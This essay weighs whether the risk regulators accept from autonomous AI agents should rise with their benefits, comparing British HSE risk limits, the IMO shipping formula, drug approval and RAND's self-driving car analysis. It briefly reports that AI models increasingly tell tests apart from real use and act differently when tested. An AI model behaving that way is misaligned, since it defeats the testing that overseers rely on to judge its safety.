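# Should acceptable risk from autonomous AI agents rise with the benefits they deliver?

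## What it means for acceptable risk to depend on benefits

Acceptable risk is the amount of risk that a society, usually through a regulator, lets an activity impose on people. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation, shipping and chemicals have put numbers on it for decades, often as a yearly chance of death. People have long disagreed about how far an activity's usefulness should change those numbers. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which sets out the methods of Britain's workplace risk regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), includes arguments for both sides. HSE observed that electricity kills people every year but saves many more by lighting and heating homes and running life-support machines. It also held that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits. Autonomous AI agents now raise the same question of whether an agent that does a great deal of good may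 impose more risk than one that does little.

### Agents and why their risk is different

An autonomous AI agent ("agent" from here on) is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools or accounts without a person approving each step. Most agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model that powers chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how they work as a loop. The model plans a next step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action such as running a program or sending an email, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. The software can also pause at chosen points for a person's approval, so whoever deploys the agent decides how autonomous it is.

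Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers, search internal records and write code for live products. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes a sharp rise in deployment during 2025 that continued into 2026. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By the end of the year, agents often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Software suits agents unusually well because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. Reid and colleagues found agents weakest in fields without that quick check, such as law and long-range planning.

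A chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its answer, and that person has a chance to catch the mistake first. An agent can take the mistaken action itself before anyone has checked it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of AI risks for auditors, gives the example of an agent that has permission to delete things and reads an instruction too broadly. It adds that an agent working at machine speed leaves no time for meaningful human review of each decision. A company can also run thousands of copies of one agent, all with the same flaws.

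A less obvious difference, which matters more for setting limits, is that an agent with a web browser, an email account and the ability to write its own programs can go wrong in an unlimited number of ways. Safety engineers normally begin by listing what can go wrong. In a hazard and operability study, a standard method for industrial plants, they apply guide words ("no", "more", "less") to each parameter of the process and ask what each deviation would cause. This works for a plant with a known set of pipes and valves. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such techniques, developed for bounded, deterministic systems, are hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Testing before release only partly solves the problem because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

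### Risk, thresholds and the word "tolerable"

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards are based, defines it this way, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the definition to AI. Some business standards use "risk" for good surprises as well as bad ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) keeps benefits out of the definition and includes them only in the decision about how much risk to accept. This separation is necessary because if benefits were already subtracted from the risk figure, nobody could use it to judge whether they justify the risk.

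Individual risk is the yearly chance that one exposed person dies or suffers harm. Societal risk is the yearly chance of events that harm many people at once. Individual risk can be very low even when societal risk is high. Suppose a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 people in a region of 10 million, and every resident is equally likely to be a victim. Each resident's individual risk is 1 in 100 million a year, a tenth of the chance of death by lightning given in HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). But for a single major industrial site, HSE later proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The failure in this example is five times as frequent as that limit. An agent that has a small effect on each of millions of people could easily pose the same combination of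 low individual risk and high societal risk.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how much estimated risk a decision-maker will accept. American aviation guidance sets the limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a proxy for a risk threshold, used because ability is easier to test than risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

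Ability is only a rough proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues observe that it shows a harm is possible but leaves out much of what makes the harm likely, including who might attempt it and where the system runs. This omission is large for agents, because a model has the same abilities whether it can only read a company's accounts or can also make payments from them, even though the risk is clearly different.

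A related term is marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what already exists. Its size depends on the baseline a company chooses, which could be a world without AI, the company's own previous model or whatever competitors have already released.

Regulators often prefer to call a permitted risk "tolerable" rather than "acceptable". The usage came into British industrial regulation through nuclear power, when Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in 1988 and revised them in 1992. People who find a risk acceptable are ready to take it "pretty well as it is", whereas people who tolerate a risk live with it to secure certain benefits, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. HSE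 added in 2001 that a risk can be tolerable even if not everybody would agree to have it imposed on them.

Calling a risk "tolerable" means accepting that some of those exposed to it may object, and that the duty to improve safety continues after permission is granted. The term also implies that the risk brings benefits. The British "tolerability of risk" framework, which grew out of this usage, sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues use "acceptable" more widely, for any risk a decision-maker allows, as is usual in debates about AI.

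### Three rules in symbols

Let R be the risk an agent imposes, B the benefit it delivers, L a limit, and q a constant that sets how much risk each unit of benefit can justify. Benefits can affect the decision in three ways.

- A benefit-scaled rule requires R ≤ qB. If the benefit doubles, the permitted risk doubles, with no upper bound.
- A capped rule requires R ≤ L, and below L it weighs benefits and costs. In the simplest version the weighing is R ≤ qB again, so the agent must pass both tests.
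- A fixed limit requires R ≤ L, whatever B is.

Suppose a gas company wants an agent to schedule repairs across its national network. The company estimates that scheduling errors would cause three deaths a year and that the agent would save $500 million a year. The regulator has set q at one expected death per $100 million of yearly benefit, and L at one expected death a year. All the figures are invented, and counting expected deaths ignores the difference between individual and societal risk. The table shows the verdicts for this plan and two variations.

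| Deployment | R (deaths a year) | B ($ million a year) | qB | Benefit-scaled rule | Capped rule | Fixed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | 3 | 500 | 5 | allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
| One region, where the agent saves little | 0.8 | 50 | 0.5 | not allowed | not allowed | allowed |
| Whole network, with extra safeguards | 0.8 | 456 | 4.56 | allowed | allowed | allowed |

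On the national plan, only the benefit-scaled rule accepts the agent, because $500 million in benefits allows five expected deaths and the agent is expected to cause three. On the regional plan, the agent's risk is under the ceiling, but its benefits are too small to justify that risk. The capped rule therefore rejects it, while the fixed limit, which ignores benefits, accepts it. The benefit-scaled rule is lenient for a very useful agent, but for an agent that does little good it can be the strictest of the three, or tied for strictest.

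How fixed L is depends on when regulators consider benefits. Official guidance often tells them to ignore benefits when a risk exceeds the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues read this as advice about applying a limit, and say that whoever sets the limit should always consider benefits. A regulator could therefore choose L with the general usefulness of agents in mind and still refuse to raise it for a particular agent. If the regulator raised L every time agents became more useful, the fixed limit would become a benefit-scaled rule with a delay. Upward drift is this kind of gradual rise in accepted risk when it happens without a new, open decision to accept more.

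These rules partly overlap with an older classification. HSE cites research that sorts regulators' criteria into three pure types. An equity-based criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually by setting a maximum risk that no benefit can override, so it is close to a fixed limit. A technology-based criterion requires only state-of-the-art controls and uses neither R nor B. A utility-based criterion compares the harm a safeguard prevents, which it counts as the benefit, with the cost of the safeguard. According to HSE, it sets no upper bound on risk. It resembles R ≤ qB in weighing benefits without capping risk, but it leaves out the benefits of the activity itself.

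### Permission, spending and authority

People often confuse the question of whether to allow an activity with the question of how much to spend on making it safer. In *Risk acceptance criteria*, a set of lecture slides for engineers, Haugen and Rausand frame the spending question as how much risk to remove before stopping. In the gas network example, the extra safeguards cost $44 million a year and prevent 2.2 deaths, or $20 million for each death prevented. Haugen and Rausand give $1 million to $15 million as the common range for the value of preventing a death, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the safeguards. Under the benefit-scaled rule, the company already has permission to run the agent and need not buy them, but under either rule with a ceiling, it must buy them or leave the agent switched off, even though they fail the cost-benefit test.

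Britain's ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") governs how much a company must spend on reducing risk. The company may omit a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. People who cite ALARP to show that regulators accept more risk for more benefit have usually confused how much to spend on safety with how much risk the benefits justify. Koessler and colleagues make a similar distinction for regulators that combine ALARP with an absolute ceiling on risk. The cost of safeguards doesn't affect the ceiling, only what a company must do below it.

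There are more options than permitting or forbidding an agent. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish criteria for accepting a risk from criteria for choosing among options, which for an AI system include delay, restricted release and further safeguards. An agent that poses an unacceptable risk with access to a whole network might be acceptable with narrower permissions. If we ask only whether the risk is worth taking, we overlook that option.

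Someone also has to decide whether the benefits justify the risk. A person who steps into traffic weighs their own risk against their own benefit. HSE noted that once society regulates a risk, the people who bear it no longer make that judgement, and the benefits may go to others. It concluded that such choices should be made through public discussion, representative institutions and legal process, with experts as advisers. Koessler and colleagues likewise regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set limits for AI, but observe that companies already make this decision implicitly each time they deploy a model.

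*agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, warns that a deployer left to choose the measure of loss or the safety margin could pick one that favours approval. It recommends declaring the decision rule before reading the results. According to Haugen and Rausand, Norway's standard for risk assessment similarly calls for acceptance criteria to be set before the analysis begins. If acceptable risk rises with benefits, the precaution must also cover the benefit estimate, because a deployer who cannot understate the risk R can still overstate the benefit B.

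### How regulators have set their limits

None of this determines how L or q should be set. Koessler and colleagues reviewed limits in aviation, nuclear power, aerospace, shipping and the handling of hazardous materials, and identified three main methods for setting them. They describe their review as non-systematic.

One way to set a limit on acceptable risk is to infer it from revealed preferences, which people or societies show by what they do (as opposed to expressed preferences, which people state when asked). HSE looked at the risks people accept in common activities such as driving. America's nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, a competing source of electricity. The comparison with coal accounts for benefits indirectly, because both industries deliver the same product, so it seems fair to ask people to accept a risk from one that they already accept from the other.

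Most of the regulators in the review appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use the same figure for individual risk, one death in a million per year. They agree much less on societal risk. The yearly chance they accept of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million down to one in a hundred billion, a 100,000-fold difference. Differences in benefit might explain some of that range, but a regulator who copies a limit does not thereby adopt the reasoning behind it. Haugen and Rausand describe a German variant for transport with an explicit derivation. It starts from the lowest death rate from technological causes of any age group, which is 2 in 10,000 a year for children aged 5 to 15, and a new system may add at most 1 in 100,000 to that rate.

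The remaining method, systematic cost-benefit analysis, is rare. The main exception in the review is shipping, where regulators worked out how much benefit to society would outweigh the risk of one death. That ratio is a working example of q. The regulators derived it from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured benefit by company revenues.

All three methods work poorly for agents. Agents have little track record from which to infer a preference, and no established industry has clearly similar benefits to copy from. Koessler and colleagues conclude that this lack of a comparable industry may make cost-benefit analysis necessary for AI, although they call it extremely difficult. The shipping method would also be hard to apply to agents, because some of the largest benefits people hope for from AI, such as basic scientific discoveries, may never appear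 in any company's revenue.

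## The case for accepting more risk when benefits are larger

People who favour a benefit-scaled rule point out that when a regulator refuses an agent, the harm it would have prevented continues. In an invented example, an ambulance service wants an agent to decide which crew goes to which emergency. The agent's mistakes would cause two deaths a year, and its quicker decisions would prevent 40. The service also wants an agent to schedule office repairs, which would cause half a death a year on average and prevent almost none. Under a fixed limit of one expected death a year, the regulator has to refuse the dispatch agent but can approve the repair agent. The limit therefore blocks a net saving of 38 lives a year but allows an agent that causes more deaths than it prevents. This is hard to defend if a preventable death counts the same whether it results from using an agent or from refusing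 one.

A fixed limit also becomes stricter as a service grows. If every company faces a limit of one expected death a year, a company whose agents serve ten million people must keep the risk per customer to a tenth of what a company serving one million is allowed. The larger company could avoid this by splitting into ten firms, each with its own limit, without making anyone safer. The test R ≤ qB doesn't have this problem, because ten times as many customers bring roughly ten times the risk and ten times the benefit. The difference matters for agents because a company can quickly add thousands of copies.

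There is also an efficiency argument. A regulator might approve an agent that causes one death for every $50 million of benefit and refuse another that would cause one death for every $500 million. Swapping the two decisions would give society ten times the benefit for the same number of deaths. Fixed limits on separate deployments allow mismatches like this, which a single value of q for all deployments prevents.

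The idea has support in safety engineering. *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry* (Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen, 2015) compares risk criteria across transport, nuclear power, chemicals and healthcare, and identifies six principles that could justify them. One is that an activity's benefits to society as a whole should justify its risks. For AI, Koessler and colleagues say that a regulator can account for greater benefits by setting a less strict threshold. They also think a company might keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too loose, because the capabilities bring substantial benefits.

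However, this argument works only if the regulator compares the agent with the best available alternative. If the ambulance service could prevent 39 of the 40 deaths with better conventional software, the agent would save only one more life, and the two deaths it causes would outweigh that. If a six-month delay would fix most of the agent's mistakes, the regulator should compare approval now with approval in six months, not with permanent refusal. The argument also lets one person's rescue offset another person's death, which many people find unfair unless those who lose out are compensated. And it sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could in theory justify even a risk of human extinction.

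### How shipping ties permitted deaths to revenue

A clear working example of a benefit-scaled rule comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for ships. The IMO uses Formal Safety Assessment to weigh risks and costs when it develops regulations. Britain proposed the method in 1993, and the IMO approved guidelines for it in 2002. It is still in use. IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), a submission from the association of societies that inspect and certify ships, counts more than 15 studies and credits some of them with making bulk carriers safer.

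Norway submitted a formula for societal risk to the IMO in 2000. *Societal risk and societal benefits* (Skjong and Eknes, 2002) describes the formula as a way to distinguish between activities by their risk and their importance to society. The fullest account is *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency that explains each step and updates the numbers. It states the principle that ships that contribute more to the economy may impose greater societal risk.

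The calculation starts with q, the number of deaths per unit of economic contribution. Norway's analysts derived q from aviation by dividing deaths in air accidents worldwide from 1990 to 1994 by airlines' passenger revenue, which gave 5.1 deaths per billion dollars. They didn't use passenger ships' own record because occasional large disasters make the long-term average hard to measure.

Multiplying q by a ship's yearly revenue B gives A, the acceptable average number of deaths per year:

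A = qB

Spouge and Skjong's updated value of q is 0.73 deaths per billion dollars. A ferry with 1,000 passengers earns about $50 million a year in tickets, so A is 0.0365 deaths a year, or about one death every 27 years.

An average doesn't distinguish a ferry that loses one passenger every 27 years from a ferry that loses nobody for 27,000 years and then sinks with everyone on board. The next step therefore spreads A over accidents of different sizes. Let F(N) be the permitted yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The formula makes this frequency fall in proportion to the number of deaths:

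F(N) = F_A / N

Here F_A is the permitted frequency of fatal accidents of any size. An accident that kills at least 100 people must be 100 times rarer than that.

F_A has to be consistent with A. Adding up F(N) for every N from 1 to N_T, the number of people on board, gives the expected number of deaths per year, because an accident that kills three people counts once at N = 1, once at N = 2 and once at N = 3. So F_A × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N_T) must equal A. Rearranging gives

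F_A = kA, where k ≈ 1 / (0.577 + ln(N_T + 1))

For 1,000 people, k is about 0.13 and F_A is about 0.0047, which Spouge and Skjong round to 0.005, or one fatal accident per 200 years of a ship's operation.

The last step puts a band around this line. Frequencies more than ten times the line are intolerable, those below a tenth of it are negligible, and the ALARP duty applies in between. For the ferry, accidents that kill 100 or more people are intolerable if they happen more often than once in 2,000 years, and negligible if they happen less often than once in 200,000.

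Both edges of the band move with revenue, so even the "intolerable" line isn't fixed. In Spouge and Skjong's calculations, a cruise ship with 4,622 passengers may have accidents of any given size about 11 times as often as one with 270 passengers before its risk becomes intolerable.

### Where the value of q comes from

A q of 0.73 means that a ship must earn about $1.4 billion for each expected death. That is almost 200 times the value of preventing a death in shipping, which Spouge and Skjong estimate at about $7 million. Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) proposed raising the IMO's official value of preventing a death from $3 million to $8.7 million. A regulator who approved any ship whose revenue exceeded $7 million per expected death would let the $50 million ferry kill seven people a year.

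The gap exists because Norway's analysts asked how many deaths per dollar a well-run industry causes and applied the answer to ships, rather than asking how much benefit is worth a life. The formula therefore has the form the welfare argument recommends, but its number comes from another industry's safety record. People can accept the number without believing that any sum of money outweighs a death. For the same reason, the formula gives little support for a much larger q on welfare grounds.

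Because q depends on aviation deaths and revenue, it changes when they do. In 2012 air accidents killed 414 people, and airlines took in $638 billion, about 12% of it from freight. That gives an updated value of 0.73, one-seventh of the original 5.1. The value fell because flying had become safer and airline revenue had grown a great deal. Inflation also accounts for some of the fall, since the original calculation used 1990 prices and the update used 2012 dollars. The value also varies widely from year to year, with far fewer deaths in 2013 and far more in 2014.

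The update lowered the permitted deaths per passenger on ships by only about an eighth, even though q fell sevenfold, which should have held ships to the rising standard of the safest comparable industry. The estimate of ticket revenue had risen sixfold, from the figure of about $8,200 a year per passenger that Norway's analysts used to $50,000, and this almost cancelled the fall in q. The limits under this rule therefore depend as much on the estimate of benefits as on the count of deaths.

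Norway's analysts also tried a second benchmark, workplace deaths per unit of national product in Norway and the United States, which came to 0.9 deaths per billion dollars. They applied this rate to the ships' crews and total operating revenue, whereas the first calculation had used passengers and ticket revenue. The two calculations gave F_A values of 0.0073 and 0.0089, and the analysts rounded both to 0.01. This agreement is reassuring, but a consultancy had already recommended the same limits in 1996, so the derivation may mostly have confirmed a familiar number.

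Shipping uses the benefit-scaled formula as a guide, alongside limits that don't depend on benefits. Spouge and Skjong say that a ship above the intolerable line probably has cost-effective safety measures available, and that the line shows which accidents to work on. Spouge and colleagues consider the method more advanced than other industries' criteria because it counts benefits consistently, but they also recommend using it as a guideline and not as proof that a risk is unacceptable. The IMO's criteria also cap individual risk at 1 in 1,000 a year for crew and 1 in 10,000 for passengers, and these caps don't rise with revenue. Skjong and Eknes expected an activity to pass all such tests.

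### The formula applied to an agent business

Skjong and Eknes thought their method could suit any activity above a certain size, and for the sake of discussion they derived a limit for asteroids hitting the Earth. The same arithmetic could be applied to AI agents.

If a hypothetical company's agents bring in $10 billion a year, the acceptable average is 7.3 deaths a year with q at 0.73 and 51 with the old q of 5.1. These figures are the middle of the band, so the risk becomes intolerable only at ten times as many deaths, or 73 and 510 a year respectively.

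The next step requires N_T, the largest number of people one accident could kill. For a ship, this comes from the passenger list. An agent has no such list, so the table uses two guesses at N_T, along with the new q, to show how often accidents of each size could happen before they became intolerable.

| Deaths in one accident | Worst case 1,000 deaths | Worst case 1 million deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
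| 1 or more | 9.8 times a year | 5.1 times a year |
| 100 or more | once in 10 years | once in 20 years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100 years | once in 200 years |
| 1 million | not possible | once in 200,000 years |

These limits are very loose by the standards of industrial safety. The British regulator's proposed limit for a single industrial site was one accident killing 50 or more people every 5,000 years. With a worst case of 1,000 deaths, the agent company would be allowed such an accident about once every five years, roughly a thousand times as often. This is because its $10 billion in revenue equals that of 200 ferries, so the formula allows it as much risk as all 200 combined.

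This is reasonable for 200 ferries, which sail in different waters with different crews, so one sinking leaves the rest afloat. But 200 copies of an agent can share a flaw and fail at the same time. The average number of deaths might be no higher than from separate failures, but most people would regard one disaster that kills 1,000 as worse than 1,000 scattered accidents that kill one person each. The formula makes almost no allowance for this. Raising the worst case from 1,000 deaths to a million only halves the permitted frequency of smaller accidents, and the 1/N slope permits an accident ten times as large a tenth as often, so frequency times deaths stays the same. Some regulators are stricter. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear limit, which falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident ten times as large must be a hundred times as rare. A regulator could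 adopt that slope for agents and keep the link to revenue.

The limits on individual risk that supplement the formula in shipping would add little protection here. If 73 deaths a year were spread evenly across ten million people, each person's yearly risk of death would be about 7 in a million, well below the limit of 1 in 10,000 for ship passengers.

Counting deaths also misses other harms that agents can cause. An example table in the IMO's guidelines counts a severe injury as a tenth of a death and a minor one as a hundredth. No such scale exists for emptied bank accounts or deleted medical records, so a business whose agents never killed anyone could easily pass the test while doing a great deal of damage.

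### Revenue as a measure of benefit

Revenue's one advantage is that accountants already audit it, but it can understate or overstate social benefit. If the $10 billion company halved its prices and kept the same customers, those customers would be $5 billion better off, yet the formula would halve the permitted deaths. An agent that a university gave away would have no permitted deaths, however useful it was, because it would earn nothing. An agent that merely lures customers from a rival, by contrast, adds to its owner's revenue without adding much to anyone's welfare, and a monopolist could get more deaths permitted by raising its prices.

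Koessler and colleagues worry mostly about undercounting benefits, but overcounting seems at least as likely for ordinary commercial agents. Revenue includes payment for work that people or older software would have done almost as well. The relevant benefit for the welfare argument is the improvement over the next-best option, which could be a small fraction of revenue.

Skjong and Eknes also said the method is unsuitable for activities of high economic value that employ few people in remote places, such as offshore oil and gas. Presumably this is because the method would permit too many deaths among a small workforce when revenues are large. Agent companies also earn a lot with few staff, but most of the people at risk from their agents would be members of the public.

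A regulator could replace revenue with a direct estimate of social benefit. This would fit the welfare argument better, but it would give companies seeking approval a reason to inflate the estimate. A similar problem arises in shipping, where the IMO allows analysts to subtract a safety measure's economic benefits from its cost before judging whether it is worthwhile. The IMO's guidelines warn that analysts can misuse this by counting more benefits for the measures they prefer, and recommend looking first at the cost without any subtraction. Germany and IACS proposed keeping that advice but justifying it instead on the grounds that benefit estimates add uncertainty. These concerns should be greater for agents, because their benefits are much harder to check than those of fire doors or lifeboats.

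### Benefits and risks in medicine

Drug regulators weigh benefits without measuring them by revenue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients. It sets no single limit on side effects, so it can approve chemotherapy that occasionally kills cancer patients, but it would not approve a headache pill with the same death rate.

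The vaccine RotaShield shows that whether a risk is acceptable can depend on the size of the benefit. It protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Its manufacturer withdrew it from the American market in 1999 after investigators linked it to a bowel obstruction in roughly one in 10,000 vaccinated infants. Rotavirus killed few children in the United States, where hospitals could treat them, but it killed hundreds of thousands a year in poorer countries. Some public health researchers argued that the vaccine was still worth using there because the benefit was much larger.

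Medicine avoids much of the trouble with revenue because benefit and harm are both changes in health, often in the same patient, who can usually refuse the drug. Trials measure both effects against a comparison group, so the benefit is an improvement over a specific alternative. The FDA also approves a drug for a stated use, not for every use a buyer might choose.

The comparison with drug approval suits an agent that does one job, such as adjusting insulin doses, for people who choose to use it. A regulator could run a trial, count complications with and without the agent, and approve it for that job alone. It could also attach conditions, as the FDA did with natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug. The manufacturer suspended sales in 2005 after patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection, and the FDA let the drug return in 2006 for patients enrolled in a monitoring programme.

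The comparison with drugs is much weaker for a general-purpose agent with a browser and a bank account. Its mistakes can harm strangers who never agreed to the risk, and it has no stated use that a trial could test. Trials also rely on patients reacting more or less independently, so that results from a few thousand predict results for millions, but copies of an agent with a shared flaw do not fail independently. AI models also increasingly behave differently when they detect a test, whereas a drug's chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial.

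### The cost of waiting for safer machines

The best-known estimate of the harm that delay can cause concerns self-driving cars. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy institute. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and human error contributes to over 90% of crashes. Kalra and Groves asked whether regulators should allow self-driving cars on the road as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers or wait until they are nearly perfect.

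*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, models future road deaths with self-driving cars in 500 scenarios, varying how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. In one comparison, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators instead hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, the cars save 580,000 lives, even though people adopt them faster, so 520,000 more people die. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the near term in most.

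This result has two causes. Human drivers keep killing people at the usual rate while regulators wait, and the model assumes that cars learn from the miles they drive, so early use makes them very safe sooner. In Kalra and Groves's analysis, waiting came close to matching early introduction only if cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which they considered implausible.

By March 2026, Waymo's self-driving taxis had covered about 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel, a tiny share of the roughly three trillion miles that Americans drive each year. By Waymo's own figures, they had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 50. An important limit on the data is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Even so, the cars became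 much safer than human drivers while they were still rare, which weakens the claim that they must spread widely in order to learn. The harm from waiting looks larger, if anything, because most people will keep relying on more dangerous human drivers for as long as such cars stay rare.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time and said that neither he nor his employers influenced the study. Kalra's own conclusion was more cautious than the headline figures. Kalra thought the best time to introduce self-driving cars was probably somewhere between when they were "slightly better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry and cost more lives than a delay would. The risk of a backlash is a reason for caution even for someone who cares only about total benefits. It applies to agents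 too, because a serious accident with one company's agent could lead governments to restrict all of them.

The argument fits some agents well, such as those that read scans or dispatch ambulances. They replace people whose error rate hospitals can measure, and every month of delay means more deaths. Most commercial agents save time and money, so delaying them does less harm than losing 26,000 lives a year. Agents can also practise in simulated workplaces before anyone gives them real accounts, so the need to learn from real use is a weaker reason to release them early.

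Agents differ from self-driving cars most in the size of their worst accident. A car that is 10% safer than a human driver can still crash, but the crash harms the people near it, and a regulator can judge most of what matters from the average over millions of trips. RAND's comparison of lives saved depends on this. An agent might make fewer mistakes than a person on every ordinary day and still, once, send the same wrong instruction to thousands of pumps or payment systems, and its average record would show nothing unusual until then. Kalra added that even for cars, there was no accepted way to tell before widespread use whether a model had reached a given level of safety.

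## The case for weighing benefits only below a fixed ceiling

The main weakness of a benefit-scaled rule is that it sets no upper limit on risk, and a capped rule adds one. People exposed to an activity then have a minimum of protection that nobody can trade away, and a useful activity can still go ahead without being as safe as engineers could make it.

HSE argued for this combination in 2001, partly because regulators who enforce only a right to protection tend to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, which makes small gains in safety very expensive.

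A ceiling also limits the damage from bad estimates. If a company overstates an agent's benefits tenfold, a benefit-scaled rule permits ten times the risk, but a capped rule still permits no more than the ceiling, L.

A fixed ceiling can block an agent that prevents more deaths than it causes. The ambulance dispatch agent in the previous section caused two deaths a year and prevented 40, and a ceiling of one expected death a year would rule it out. But the result depends heavily on how the regulator defines the ceiling. Britain's main limits apply to the risk to each exposed person. In a city of one million people, two deaths a year is an annual risk of 1 in 500,000 per person, far below the British ceiling for the public, so a regulator could approve the agent.

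### The three regions and their numbers

The best-developed capped rule is Britain's tolerability of risk framework, which HSE extended in 2001 from nuclear power to workplace hazards in general. Its three regions have these boundaries for the yearly chance that one person dies:

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What the operator must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | reduce the risk or stop |
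| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million | keep precautions in place and make any reasonably practicable improvements |

HSE explained in 1992 that it based its limit for workers, a risk of 1 in 1,000, on about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced a higher risk. For the public, HSE chose a limit ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower boundary, one in a million, was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home.

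The upper limits "rarely bite", as HSE put it in 2001, because they are based on the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999–2000 the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, well inside the tolerable region. The ALARP duty therefore creates most of the pressure to improve safety, rather than the ceiling. Regulators can also set stricter targets for new installations. After Michael Barnes's inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, HSE adopted a benchmark for new nuclear stations of 1 in 100,000 for any member of the public, partly because designers could achieve it.

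HSE's ceiling has exceptions. It rules out activities in the unacceptable region "whatever the level of benefits", but allows them to continue for "exceptional reasons", such as when emergency crews briefly take intolerable risks to save lives. It also describes its numbers as guidelines that regulators should interpret with common sense. A company could use that flexibility to argue that its agent is exceptionally valuable, so a regulator who wanted a true cap would have to define the exceptions narrowly in advance.

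### Setting a ceiling for agents

The British limit for accidents that kill many people at once is one accident with 50 or more deaths every 5,000 years. It comes from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The number is less exact than it looks. An advisory committee had used the same study to set a limit of one accident with 500 deaths every 5,000 years, as HSE described in 1992. The committee allowed accidents with fewer deaths to happen more often, so its limit for 50 deaths was one accident every 500 years, ten times as often as HSE later proposed.

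Applying such a limit to agents requires deciding what counts as one activity. HSE set its limit for a "single major industrial activity", which could be all of a company's chemical units on one site, a cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. An agent service is more like the pipeline than the site, because it runs across many places under one operator. But several companies may build their agents on the same model, and a flaw in the model could affect all of them. If the limit applied to each company separately, the total risk from that flaw could be several times the limit.

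HSE faced the same problem with nuclear power. It recognised that any reactor in a national programme could cause the feared accident, so the combined risk from all the reactors mattered. It still applied its limit to each plant, because governments would decide on new plants one at a time and nobody knew how safe future designs would be. A limit on each agent is harder to defend because companies can add copies in minutes, without a separate decision on each.

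HSE's numerical limits, like the shipping formula, count only deaths. Chemical regulation shows how to set a limit without counting deaths. For substances with serious health effects and no known safe level, HSE described a "maximum exposure limit" on how much of them workers may breathe in. Employers must stay below it and reduce exposure further as far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors can measure the concentration in the air, so they can enforce the limit even when nobody can estimate the chance of cancer. A regulator could similarly cap how much money an agent may move, or how many computers it may change, without a person's approval.

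Usefulness still affects where a ceiling of this kind is set. Regulators set each chemical limit at a level reasonably practicable for the work in which exposure is hardest to control. If they set the cap for agents the same way, the use that most needed wide permissions would determine the limit for every other use.

### What "reasonably practicable" requires

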